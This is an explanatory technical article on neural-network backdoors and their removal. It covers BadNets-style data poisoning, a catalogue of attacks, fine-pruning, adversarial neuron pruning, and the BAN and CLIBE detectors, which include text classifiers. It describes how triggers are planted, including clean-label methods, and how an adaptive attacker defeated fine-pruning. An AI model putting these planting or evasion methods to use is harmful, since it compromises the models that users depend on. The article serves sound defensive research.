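# Removing backdoors from neural networks by perturbing, masking and pruning neurons

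## Backdoored networks and the task of repairing them

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The network, in most research an image classifier, classifies ordinary pictures correctly. When a picture contains a certain mark, called the trigger, the network assigns it to a class the attacker chose, called the target class. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) were among the first to describe the attack, in *BadNets*. They trained a backdoored street-sign detector that did about as well on normal signs as one without a backdoor. They then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

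Training a large network takes so much data and computing that many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model, which may contain a backdoor. Testing the model on held-out images gives little protection. When Gu and colleagues backdoored a handwritten-digit classifier in 90 different ways, its error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor. A user who suspects a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. One family of repair methods looks for the few units that carry the backdoor and switches them off.

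### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) ran the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. This standard dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. They chose "plane" as the target class, pasted a 3×3 checkerboard into the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images from the other nine classes, and relabelled those images as planes. They then trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, on the altered training set for 200 passes. The trained network classified 93.73% of clean test images correctly and classified 99.97% of images with the checkerboard as planes.

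Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average error over all the examples. A frog labelled "plane" counts as an error, and the network can remove that error only by detecting something that distinguishes this frog from the thousands of correctly labelled frogs. The checkerboard is the one feature that all the mislabelled images share. The network still learns the ordinary task from the other images, including what a plane without a checkerboard looks like. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that the attack works properly only if the trigger is sufficient but not necessary for the target class.

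Gu and colleagues also found that three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of one of their traffic-sign networks became active if and only if the trigger was in the picture. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. Repair by pruning relies on backdoors usually behaving similarly, so that a defender can remove the neurons they occupy without badly damaging the rest of the network.

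Anyone who looks through the training data may notice mislabelled images, which could expose the attack. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst included about 20 of the 100 poisoned images. Attackers can avoid this by leaving the labels unchanged. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, which put the trigger on images from other classes and change their labels, from clean-label attacks, which put it only on images that already belong to the target class. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because a plane with a checkerboard patch is still recognisably a plane, so the network can classify it without learning the checkerboard. When Turner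 and colleagues added the patch to correctly labelled images without other changes, the attack passed 50% success for only one class, even at 25% poisoning.

Ten attacks come up in the tests of pruning methods:

- BadNets: the attacker pastes a small fixed patch into images and changes their labels.
- Blend, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*: a pattern $k$ covers the whole image $x$ faintly, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used random noise as the pattern.
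- Trojan: the attacker takes a finished network, works backwards from its neurons to an effective trigger, and fine-tunes the network to respond to it, according to the short account by Nguyen and Tran (2020) in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*.
- SIG, from Barni and colleagues: faint sinusoidal stripes on images of the target class, with the labels unchanged.
- Clean-label, as the name of one particular attack by Turner and colleagues: slight distortions make target-class images harder to recognise, so that the network leans on the patch the attacker then adds.
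- Input-aware, also called Dynamic, from Nguyen and Tran: a second network generates a different trigger for each image, and one image's trigger does not work on another.
- WaNet: the attacker warps the image slightly, so there is no fixed pattern at all, as Chai and Chen (2022) describe it in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*.
- Feature collision: the attacker alters harmless images until their representation inside the network matches that of target-class images, in the definition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).
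- LIRA: the attacker optimises an invisible trigger and the network's weights together, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defenses.
- Adaptive-Blend: a faint image-wide pattern like Blend's, which Wu and colleagues class as dynamic where Blend's is static.

An attacker needs only access to the training data to carry out the BadNets, Blend, SIG, clean-label and Adaptive-Blend attacks. Trojan, input-aware, WaNet and LIRA require control of the training itself, so they fit the case where a user downloads a trained model.

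The attacker also chooses how the network should classify triggered images. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image is assigned to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the image's original class. Wu and Wang mapped class 0 to class 1, class 1 to class 2 and so on, with class 9 mapped to class 0. An all-to-all backdoor therefore has no single target class for a defender to look for.

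### What the defender has to work with

The defender has a finished network that someone else trained. In the setting of Chai and Chen, which is typical, the defender does not know the trigger, the target class, or even whether there is a backdoor, and cannot access the original training data. The defender has only a small set of clean images of the kind the network was trained on, called the defense data. For CIFAR-10, the usual amount is 500 images, or 1% of the training set, though Wu and Wang also tried 50, and Chai and Chen used as few as one image per class.

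Continuing to train the network on those clean images (fine-tuning) often fails to remove the backdoor when only a few hundred images are available, and it can make the network less accurate. Wu and Wang tried it against Blend with 500 images. At a low learning rate, the trigger still worked on 47.17% of images. Doubling the rate brought that down to 10.20%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.82% to 88.98%. With 50 images, the trigger worked almost every time at either rate. These results are a reason to change less of the network and choose the changes carefully.

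### Measuring success

Researchers judge a repair by two numbers. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of images without a trigger that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class. A good repair barely changes ACC and lowers ASR to the level of a network without a backdoor. Researchers can compute ASR because they planted the trigger, but a real defender cannot because they don't know what the trigger is.

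Papers disagree on what an honest network would show, because they count different images. Wu and Wang drop all test images that already belong to the target class. With $T(x)$ for image $x$ plus the trigger, $y$ for its true class and $t$ for the target class, their measure is

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right].$$

The attack success rate (ASR) excludes images that already belong to the attacker's target class. If the target class is "plane", classifying a plane as a plane is not evidence of a backdoor, so it is not counted, and a perfect repair has an ASR near 0%. The exclusion also makes all-to-one results comparable with all-to-all results, since no image in an all-to-all attack already belongs to its target class.

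Chai and Chen include target-class images when they measure ASR. With $c$ classes of equal size, a network without a backdoor puts about $1/c$ of all triggered images in the target class because they belong there. This is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 2.3% for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They consider a backdoor removed once ASR is below $1.5/c$, which is 15% for CIFAR-10.

So an ASR of 10% is a complete success in one paper and a partial failure in the other. A rough conversion is possible if one assumes that triggered planes still come out as planes:

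$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all images}} \approx \frac{1}{c} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)\text{ASR}_{\text{target class dropped}}.$$

By this calculation, Chai and Chen's 15% limit corresponds to about 5.6% in Wu and Wang's terms. When target-class images are counted, an ASR far below 10% is not a better result, because it means the network has stopped recognising real members of that class. After repair, one small network in Chai and Chen's tests had an ASR of 0.15%, but its ACC had fallen from 86.22% to 47.87%.

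A repaired network can have a low ASR and still misclassify triggered images, so Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class.

### Neurons, masks and worst cases

A neuron takes the outputs $\mathbf{h}$ of the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

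$$h_k = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_k^\top \mathbf{h} + b_k).$$

A convolutional network, the usual type for images, slides small filters made of weights across the picture. Each filter produces a map of where it responded, called a channel, and the pruning literature counts each channel as one neuron. Wu and Wang note that, by this count, a ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, which is why a few hundred images can be enough to choose among the neurons.

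Pruning a neuron means removing it, in practice by setting its weights to zero. A mask is a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the neuron's weights, so a mask of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged and a mask of 0 removes it. Deciding whether to keep or remove each of 4,810 neurons allows far too many combinations to try. Because masks can also take values between 0 and 1, an algorithm can improve all of them gradually, using the same gradient steps that train networks. A cut-off called the pruning threshold then determines which neurons to keep and which to remove.

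Most modern image networks add a complication called batch normalization, or BatchNorm. This layer takes each channel's values $z$, subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{s} + \beta.$$

Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by 1.4 scales $z$, $\mu$ and $s$ by the same factor, so the layer's output does not change. Methods that scale neurons therefore have to act on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ instead.

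Several of the methods also solve a min-max problem. Write $L$ for the network's error on the defense data, $m$ for the masks and $\delta$ for some disturbance of limited size, for example a change to the weights or a pattern added to the images. The task is

$$\min_{m}\ \max_{\delta}\ L(m, \delta).$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation that most harms the current network. The outer part adjusts the masks so that even this perturbation does little harm. An algorithm alternates between the two, one or a few steps at a time, because changing the masks can change which perturbation is worst. The defender carries out both parts without help from the attacker.

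### Fine-pruning, and why its rule was too coarse

The first pruning defense used no optimisation of this sort. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) observed that backdoor neurons are mostly inactive on clean images. The method feeds clean data through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. It stops when accuracy on clean data has dropped by more than 4%. In the experiments, the first neurons removed had no effect on clean or triggered inputs. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and removing them made ASR fall sharply, but only after 68% to 82% of the neurons were gone.

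Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three attacks. The first made a face recogniser identify anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person, and pruning cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 0%. The second used a noise pattern as the trigger for a recogniser of spoken digits, and its ASR fell from 77% to 13%. The third used a Post-it note as the trigger on traffic signs, and its ASR fell from 98% to 35%. The traffic-sign figure is not quite comparable with the others, because that attacker wanted any wrong answer and Liu and colleagues measured success by the relative loss of accuracy.

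Those are the results of pruning alone. Fine-pruning adds fine-tuning on clean data, and the combination left attack success rates of 0%, 2% and 28.8%. Fine-tuning without pruning left 43.5% on speech and 92.1% on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues argue convincingly that the gap arises because a neuron that is inactive on clean images receives almost no gradient from them, so fine-tuning barely changes the neurons responsible for the backdoor.

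A neuron's inactivity on clean data is only indirect evidence that it carries a backdoor, and an attacker can make that evidence misleading. Liu and colleagues showed this by training a clean network, removing its least active neurons, and training the backdoor into the rest. They then restored the removed neurons with lower biases to keep them inactive. A defender who prunes the least active neurons now removes the restored ones and leaves the backdoor in place. On the face recogniser, the attack success rate (ASR) fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. On speech, reducing ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before the attacker adapted. Fine-tuning after pruning made the defense effective again, reducing ASR to 0% on faces and speech and 36.6% on traffic signs.

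Newer triggers caused problems for pruning even without decoys. Wu and Wang ran the full fine-pruning procedure on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images. It reduced the attack success rate to 5.34% on BadNets (excluding target-class images), but left it at 65.39% on Blend, 20.73% on the all-to-one version of the input-aware attack, and 32.36% on the all-to-all version. Nguyen and Tran had already pruned their own input-aware networks step by step and found that clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate.

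This may be partly because a trigger does not need dedicated neurons. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron fires, or can suppress neurons that clean images activate, and average activation on clean data reveals neither. The pruning rule also covers only one layer. Wu and Wang extended pruning to all layers and ranked neurons by how much harm small changes to their weights can do.

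## Why small weight changes make a backdoored network fail

Most attacks on a trained classifier change its input, but Wu and Wang searched for small changes to its neurons that would cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones under changes of the same size, and they mostly predicted the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger.

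### The perturbation

For each neuron $k$, Wu and Wang multiply the weights by one factor and the bias by another:

$$h_k = \sigma\big((1+\delta_k)\,\mathbf{w}_k^\top \mathbf{h} + (1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big).$$

Both $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ must lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, each factor can take any value from 0.6 to 1.4. All the weights of a neuron share one factor, so the perturbation can change how strongly the neuron responds but not the pattern it responds to. Sharing factors also keeps the search small, since a ResNet-18 has only 9,620 factors to choose, two for each neuron.

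The search looks for the factors that do the most damage:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot \mathbf{w},\ (1+\xi)\odot \mathbf{b}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the network's average loss on clean images, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor. The algorithm, projected gradient descent, starts from random values within the allowed range. It repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then moves any value that has left the range back into it. The formula has no target class, so any kind of error counts. But the same factors apply to every image, which favours changes that cause errors on many images.

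### What happened to clean and backdoored networks

Wu and Wang ran this search on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a BadNets backdoor and one had an input-aware backdoor. Both backdoors had "plane" as the target class. The search took 300 steps of size 0.001. Larger budgets caused more errors in all three networks, and both backdoored networks had a higher error rate than the clean one at every budget. The backdoored networks classified most of the images they got wrong as "plane", while the clean network's errors went to other classes, such as "cat".

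A more ordinary explanation, class imbalance, has to be ruled out. The BadNets attack relabels images as planes, so a training set with 5,000 images per class ends up with 7,250 "planes" and 4,750 images in each other class. A network trained on so many "planes" might predict that class whenever it is perturbed, even without a backdoor.

To check whether class imbalance explains the effect, Wu and Wang replaced the mislabelled images with extra pictures of real planes and trained a clean network on this equally unbalanced set. Under perturbation, its error rate nearly matched that of the ordinary clean network, and it classified far fewer images as planes than the BadNets network did. They also tested a network with a SIG backdoor, an attack that changes no labels and so leaves the class sizes equal. That network still made more errors than the clean ones, mostly by misclassifying images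 as planes. Class imbalance therefore cannot explain much of the effect.

### How the perturbation wakes a dormant neuron

Wu and Wang base their explanation on the observation behind fine-pruning, that backdoor neurons output almost nothing on clean images. Multiplying such a neuron's weights by the right factors can activate it without a trigger.

Take a neuron with the common nonlinearity ReLU, which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose that on some clean image its weighted input is 0.5 and its bias is −0.6. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the search can multiply the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6:

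$$1.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times (-0.6) = 0.7 - 0.36 = 0.34.$$

The neuron now fires. During the poisoned training, later layers learned to raise the score for "plane" sharply when this neuron is active, so the network's output for the image shifts towards that class. The same happens with most other images, so activating this neuron is an efficient way to raise the loss.

More generally, if one term is $p$ and the other is $-q$, the neuron wakes when

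$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The positive term must be at least 82% as large as the negative one at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but only 43% as large at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. A larger budget can therefore activate neurons that are more deeply dormant.

Changing a dormant neuron's own weights and bias can raise its output substantially only when its weighted input and bias have opposite signs. Suppose the weighted input is −0.5 and the bias is −0.6. The search can at most shrink both, which gives −0.3 − 0.36 = −0.66, and the output is still 0. No $\varepsilon$ below 1 can change the sign of either term. Wu and Wang remark in a footnote that shrinking a negative term still increases the neuron's output, but when both terms are negative, it increases only the sum inside the ReLU. Their main example, a dormant neuron whose two terms are both positive, doesn't work well either,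 because its output can be near zero only if both terms are tiny, and multiplying them by 1.4 leaves them tiny. When the signs match, changes in earlier layers must alter the inputs $\mathbf{h}$ until the weighted input is large enough. The search perturbs all layers together, so it can find such combinations.

BatchNorm creates a different problem, because it cancels any factor that a neuron's weights and bias share. (This holds when the layer computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images. With stored values from training, the cancellation fails.) Wu and Wang therefore perturb BatchNorm's scale and shift instead:

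$$(1+\delta_k)\,\gamma_k\,\frac{z-\mu}{s} + (1+\xi_k)\,\beta_k.$$

The arithmetic of the example still applies, with 0.5 as the scaled value and −0.6 as the shift. The hopeless case is rarer with BatchNorm because normalized values average zero over the batch, so almost every channel has a positive scaled value at some positions in some images.

### Why training leaves backdoored networks fragile

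Dormant neurons explain how a perturbation can set off a backdoor, and the shape of the loss around the trained weights may explain why a small one is enough. Close to a minimum, a small change $d$ to the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ measures how steeply the loss rises in the direction where it rises fastest. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, tracked this eigenvalue while training a clean network and networks with four different backdoors on CIFAR-10. After about 100 passes through the data, it was much larger in all the backdoored networks than in the clean one. They attribute this to backdoored networks having to fit both clean and poisoned data.

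Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem about an upper limit on the steepness. A higher limit allows a sharper minimum but doesn't require one, so the measurements are better evidence. Steepness explains why backdoored networks make more errors, but not why those errors fall in the target class.

A theorem by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, covers both points for a very simple text classifier. Each input is a sequence of vectors that lie near $+\mu$ for the target class and near $-\mu$ for the other class. The trigger shifts the first vector by a small amount $\mu_t$, at right angles to $\mu$. The network multiplies every vector by the same weights $\mathbf{w}$, applies a ReLU, takes a weighted average and subtracts a constant $b$. A positive result means the target class. Set

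$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\lVert\mu_t\rVert}{\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

and assume it is below ¼. If the networks fit their data well and $\mu$ is long enough, no change to $\mathbf{w}$ of relative size $\varepsilon$ makes the clean network assign more than a small share of the other class's inputs to the target class. For the backdoored network, some change of that size sends nearly all of them there.

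A numerical case shows the reason. Let $\mu$ have length 10 and $\mu_t$ length 1, so that $\varepsilon$ is about 0.14, let the first vector count for half of the average, and ignore noise. The clean network can use $b = 1$ and weights of length 0.2 along $\mu$. Its result is then $0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 1$ for the target class and $0 - 1 = -1$ for the other. The backdoored network needs those same weights and must also turn −1 into 1 when the trigger is present. Writing $w_t$ for its weight in the direction of the trigger,

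$$0.5 \times (-2 + w_t) - 1 = 1,$$

which gives $w_t = 6$. The part of $\mathbf{w}$ that does the ordinary classification is now 0.2 in a vector of length about 6. Reversing that part, from 0.2 to −0.2, makes the network assign clean inputs of the other class to the target class. The change has size 0.4, which is twice the length of the clean network's weights but less than 7% of the length of the backdoored network's.

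On this account, a subtle trigger requires large weights, and ordinary classification then depends on weights that are small by comparison. This fits *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023), which links backdoors to neurons with unusually large weights. A perturbation proportional to weight size changes those neurons most in absolute terms. But the theorem lets $\mathbf{w}$ change in any direction, whereas Wu and Wang only rescale whole neurons, so their perturbation could not reverse one part of $\mathbf{w}$ and leave the rest unchanged. The theorem therefore supports the general idea that backdoored networks are fragile more than it supports their particular perturbation.

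### Detecting a backdoor by perturbing the network

If backdoored networks collapse towards the target class, a defender can perturb a suspect network and see which class its errors fall into. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) built a detector on this idea. It uses the same maximization as Wu and Wang, with 1% of the training images (held out from the attacker's training), 30 steps and a budget of 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The maximization was unreliable by itself. Repeated searches on the same network gave very different results, which Xu and colleagues suspect was due to the random starting points.

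They therefore added a second step that separates the features used for ordinary classification from the rest. Let $g(x)$ be the features that reach the final layer $f_L$. A mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1 solves

$$\min_m\ L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m)\big) - L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m))\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The first term pushes the mask to select features that classify clean images correctly, and the second pushes it to leave out features that classify them badly. The third keeps the mask small, because otherwise it would cover every feature. BAN then runs the perturbed network with only the remaining features, $1-m$, where any backdoor should have more influence. If the errors are concentrated in one class, BAN reports a backdoor with that class as the target. For all-to-all attacks, it checks the predictions separately for each original class.

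Xu and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks for each attack on each of three architectures. The table adds up the architectures, so each entry is out of 60. Neural Cleanse is an older detector that reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for a suspiciously small one. The table uses Xu and colleagues' improved version of BTI-DBF, which separates features much as BAN does but does not perturb the weights. Bpp is an attack that hides its trigger in slight changes to the image's colour values.

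| Networks reported as backdoored, out of 60 | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF (improved) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets | 56 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend | 59 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 54 | 59 |
| Bpp | 9 | 50 | 58 |

BAN correctly classified 350 of the 360 networks and raised no false alarms. Its advantage was largest on triggers that vary from image to image or are hard to see, presumably because it doesn't have to reconstruct them. It did slightly worse than Neural Cleanse on Blend, but it found all 20 networks with a backdoor that works only on images from one class, a type Neural Cleanse always missed. Checking a ResNet-18 took about 56 seconds because BAN does not repeat its search for every possible target class.

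The effect is clearest in a small fully connected network. After the perturbation and the mask, the backdoored version assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, while the clean version assigned 419. The settings need care, though. Xu and colleagues lowered the perturbation budget to 0.1 for a 200-class set of larger images, because too much noise makes any network fail. In one example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced the mask's total from 7,898 to 597, out of a possible 8,192. They use 0.75, which is within that sensitive range.

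The same perturbation can help repair a backdoored network. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-18 networks to classify clean images correctly both with and without the perturbation. Across five attacks, average ASR fell from 99.32% to 2.21%, and ACC fell from 93.80% to 92.43%. Ordinary fine-tuning left average ASR at 38.76%, and ASR on the Blend attack at 99.99%.

Perturbing weights also reveals backdoors in text classifiers. CLIBE, the detector that accompanies the theorem above, targets triggers such as a writing style or sentence structure, which have no fixed words to reconstruct. It changes the weights of one attention layer (a layer that combines information from different words) until the network assigns up to 80 sample sentences to a suspected target class. It then checks whether the same change carries over to other sentences. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, CLIBE detected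 75% to 100% of backdoored models when the trigger worked on every class, with false alarms on at most 10% of clean models. When a sentence-structure trigger worked on only one class, detection fell to 58%. They also checked 49 popular public models and found one that probably had a backdoor. Given the false-alarm rate, one detection among 49 models would be weak evidence by itself, but they also gave the hosting site detailed evidence of the model's behaviour.

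These detectors need clean examples or ordinary text, but *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) needs no data. It feeds random noise directly into a network's final layers, and a backdoored network is more likely to respond by choosing the target class.

### From fragile networks to suspicious neurons

Pruning also requires the defender to know which neurons to remove. Wu and Wang infer that the neurons most sensitive to perturbation are the ones closely related to the backdoor. Their collapse experiment does not show this directly, because it changes all the neurons at once and counts the errors of the whole network.

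One reason for doubt is that clean networks also fail under perturbation, though less than backdoored ones. They have no backdoor neurons, so some neurons that do ordinary work must be sensitive too. The clean network in Wu and Wang's experiment also predicted some wrong classes more often than others, whereas Xu and colleagues describe clean networks' errors as spread evenly over the classes. A defender who doesn't know the target class therefore has to judge how strongly the errors concentrate.

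Clean networks are also less robust to small weight changes than the experiment might suggest. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg and Goel (2020) put working backdoors into clean image and text models by making very small relative changes to the weights. They could adjust weights individually and aimed at a trigger they had chosen, which gave them far more freedom than scaling each neuron by a single factor. A clean network can therefore also be close to a backdoored one, but rescaling whole neurons to cause errors is much less likely to produce a backdoor.

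Wu and Wang's repairs suggest that a neuron can be sensitive to weight changes without being part of the backdoor. Against the Blend attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.4, they perturbed the network with a single gradient step, pruned the 233 neurons that mask learning selected, and reduced ASR to 0.46%. When they used ten steps, which search for a more harmful perturbation, they pruned 296 neurons, but ASR was still 31.34%. They explain that a large budget makes too many neurons sensitive, so the method can no longer separate those that carry the backdoor from the rest. At a budget of 0.1, extra steps did help. The perturbation has to be strong enough to activate the backdoor neurons while leaving most of the others stable.

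## How adversarial neuron pruning learns which neurons to remove

Wu and Wang's method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives every neuron a mask and trains all the masks together on the defense data, instead of testing neurons one at a time. It perturbs the network at every training step. The masks fall towards zero on neurons that do more harm under perturbation than they help ordinary classification, and ANP removes those neurons at the end.

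### The objective

ANP looks for the masks that solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{m}\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(\mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{w},\ \mathbf{b}) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((\mathbf{m}+\delta)\odot\mathbf{w},\ (1+\xi)\odot\mathbf{b}\big)\Big].$$

The term multiplied by $\alpha$ is the masked network's loss on clean images. The term multiplied by $1-\alpha$ is its loss on the same images under the worst perturbation of its neurons. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and stability.

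The objective favours a low mask for a backdoor neuron that is inactive on clean images, because lowering the mask reduces the damage a perturbation can do without changing the clean loss. If a neuron helps to recognise wings, lowering its mask makes the network worse at recognising planes, with or without a perturbation, so the mask stays high. For neurons that are useful but also cause many errors when perturbed, the outcome depends on $\alpha$.

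The masks multiply only the weights. Wu and Wang leave the biases alone because removing them would cost extra accuracy. A pruned neuron therefore still outputs a constant, $\sigma(b_k)$, but the constant is the same for every image, so the neuron can no longer pass on any sign of a trigger. In networks with BatchNorm, the mask acts on the scale $\gamma$ instead, just as the perturbation does:

$$(m_k+\delta_k)\,\gamma_k\,\frac{z-\mu}{s} + (1+\xi_k)\,\beta_k.$$

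Adversarial neuron pruning adds the perturbation to the mask, so the factor on a neuron's weights can lie between $m_k-\varepsilon$ and $m_k+\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a neuron with a mask of 0 gets a factor between −0.4 and 0.4. A mask of 0 therefore doesn't remove the neuron from the network during training, because the perturbation can restore its weights to up to 40% of their full size, with the same or the opposite sign.

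This partial revival also means that a mask that fell to 0 by mistake can rise again. Without the perturbation, a ReLU neuron with a negative bias and a mask of 0 would output 0 on every image, so its mask would receive no gradient and could never recover. The perturbation sometimes makes the neuron active, which allows its mask to receive a gradient.

The dormant neuron from the earlier example, with a weighted input of 0.5 and a bias of −0.6, shows how far a mask has to fall. Under the most harmful change to its own parameters, the sum inside the ReLU is

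$$(m+0.4)\times 0.5 + 0.6\times(-0.6) = 0.5\,m - 0.16.$$

At $m=1$ this value is 0.34 and the neuron fires. Below $m=0.32$ it is negative, so no perturbation of this neuron alone can activate it on this image. But perturbations in earlier layers can increase the neuron's input, and then $m$ must be lower to keep the neuron inactive.

### One iteration

All masks start at 1, so training begins with the network as the defender received it. Each iteration then does the following:

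1. Draw a batch of 128 images from the defense data, with random crops and flips.
2. Draw starting values $\delta_0$ and $\xi_0$ for every neuron, uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss of the masked and perturbed network. Move every value by a full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so that $\delta = \delta_0 + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$, and likewise for $\xi$.
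4. Clip both $\delta$ and $\xi$ back into the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.
5. Hold the perturbation fixed and take a gradient step on the masks that lowers the weighted sum of the two losses.
6. Set any mask below 0 to 0 and any mask above 1 to 1.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 and the gradient points toward a larger factor for some neuron. If the random start was 0.25, the step takes it to 0.65 and clipping brings it back to 0.4. If the start was −0.1, it ends at 0.3. Half of all starting values end at the limit and the rest end evenly spread between 0 and the limit, so the average size is three quarters of $\varepsilon$, or 0.3. One step therefore produces a fairly large perturbation, but it solves the inner maximization only roughly, because the algorithm computes every direction at a single random point and ignores how the changes interact.

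The random start also matters for dormant neurons. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 for every image in the batch has no gradient, so a search that began from the unperturbed weights would leave it unperturbed. Random starting values activate some of these neurons by chance, and the gradient step can then raise their output further.

By default, Wu and Wang use $\varepsilon = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.2$, a learning rate of 0.2 with momentum 0.9, and 2,000 iterations on 500 images. Each pass through the images takes four batches, so training makes about 500 passes. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 gives the perturbed loss four times the weight of the clean loss.

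When training ends, ANP prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and resets all the other masks to 1. Wu and Wang's released code saves the masks to a file before pruning, so a defender can try a different threshold without training again. Because the masks are rounded to 0 or 1, the final network is not exactly the one whose loss ANP minimized. For example, a neuron with a mask of 0.3 is at 30% of its strength when training ends, then returns to full strength. ANP does no fine-tuning afterwards to correct for this.

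### Why 500 images are enough

Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on 500 images adjusts about 22,000 weights per image, enough to fit those images perfectly in ways that do not carry over to others. ANP learns masks for neurons instead, and because the network has far fewer neurons than weights, this amounts to fewer than ten masks per image.

The count probably understates the difference. ANP starts from a network that already classifies well, and a mask can only weaken a neuron, so ANP cannot learn new features from the 500 images. Rounding at the end reduces each mask to a decision to keep or remove the neuron, so small errors in a mask matter only if they move it across the cut-off.

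### Results on six attacks

Wu and Wang compared ANP with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair. Mode connectivity repair connects two backdoored models by a curve through weight space and uses a model from partway along it. Every method used the same 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, and ANP used the same settings against every attack. The table gives ASR in percent, excluding images that already belong to the target class, and the average loss of ACC in percentage points. Each figure is an average over five runs.

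| Repair | BadNets | Blend | Input-aware, all-to-one | Input-aware, all-to-all | Clean-label | SIG | Average ACC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97 | 100.00 | 98.49 | 92.88 | 99.94 | 94.26 | – |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 11.70 | 47.17 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 12.51 | 0.40 | 3.53 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 2.95 | 10.20 | 1.70 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 0.39 | 7.04 |
| Fine-pruning | 5.34 | 65.39 | 20.73 | 32.36 | 3.40 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
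| Mode connectivity repair | 5.70 | 13.57 | 30.23 | 35.17 | 12.77 | 0.52 | 7.70 |
| ANP | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 3.98 | 0.28 | 1.47 |

ANP brought ASR below 1% on five of the six attacks and lost the least accuracy on average. Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate came closest on ASR but lost almost five times as much accuracy. Its results on Blend also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20.64 points over the five runs, compared with 0.23 for ANP.

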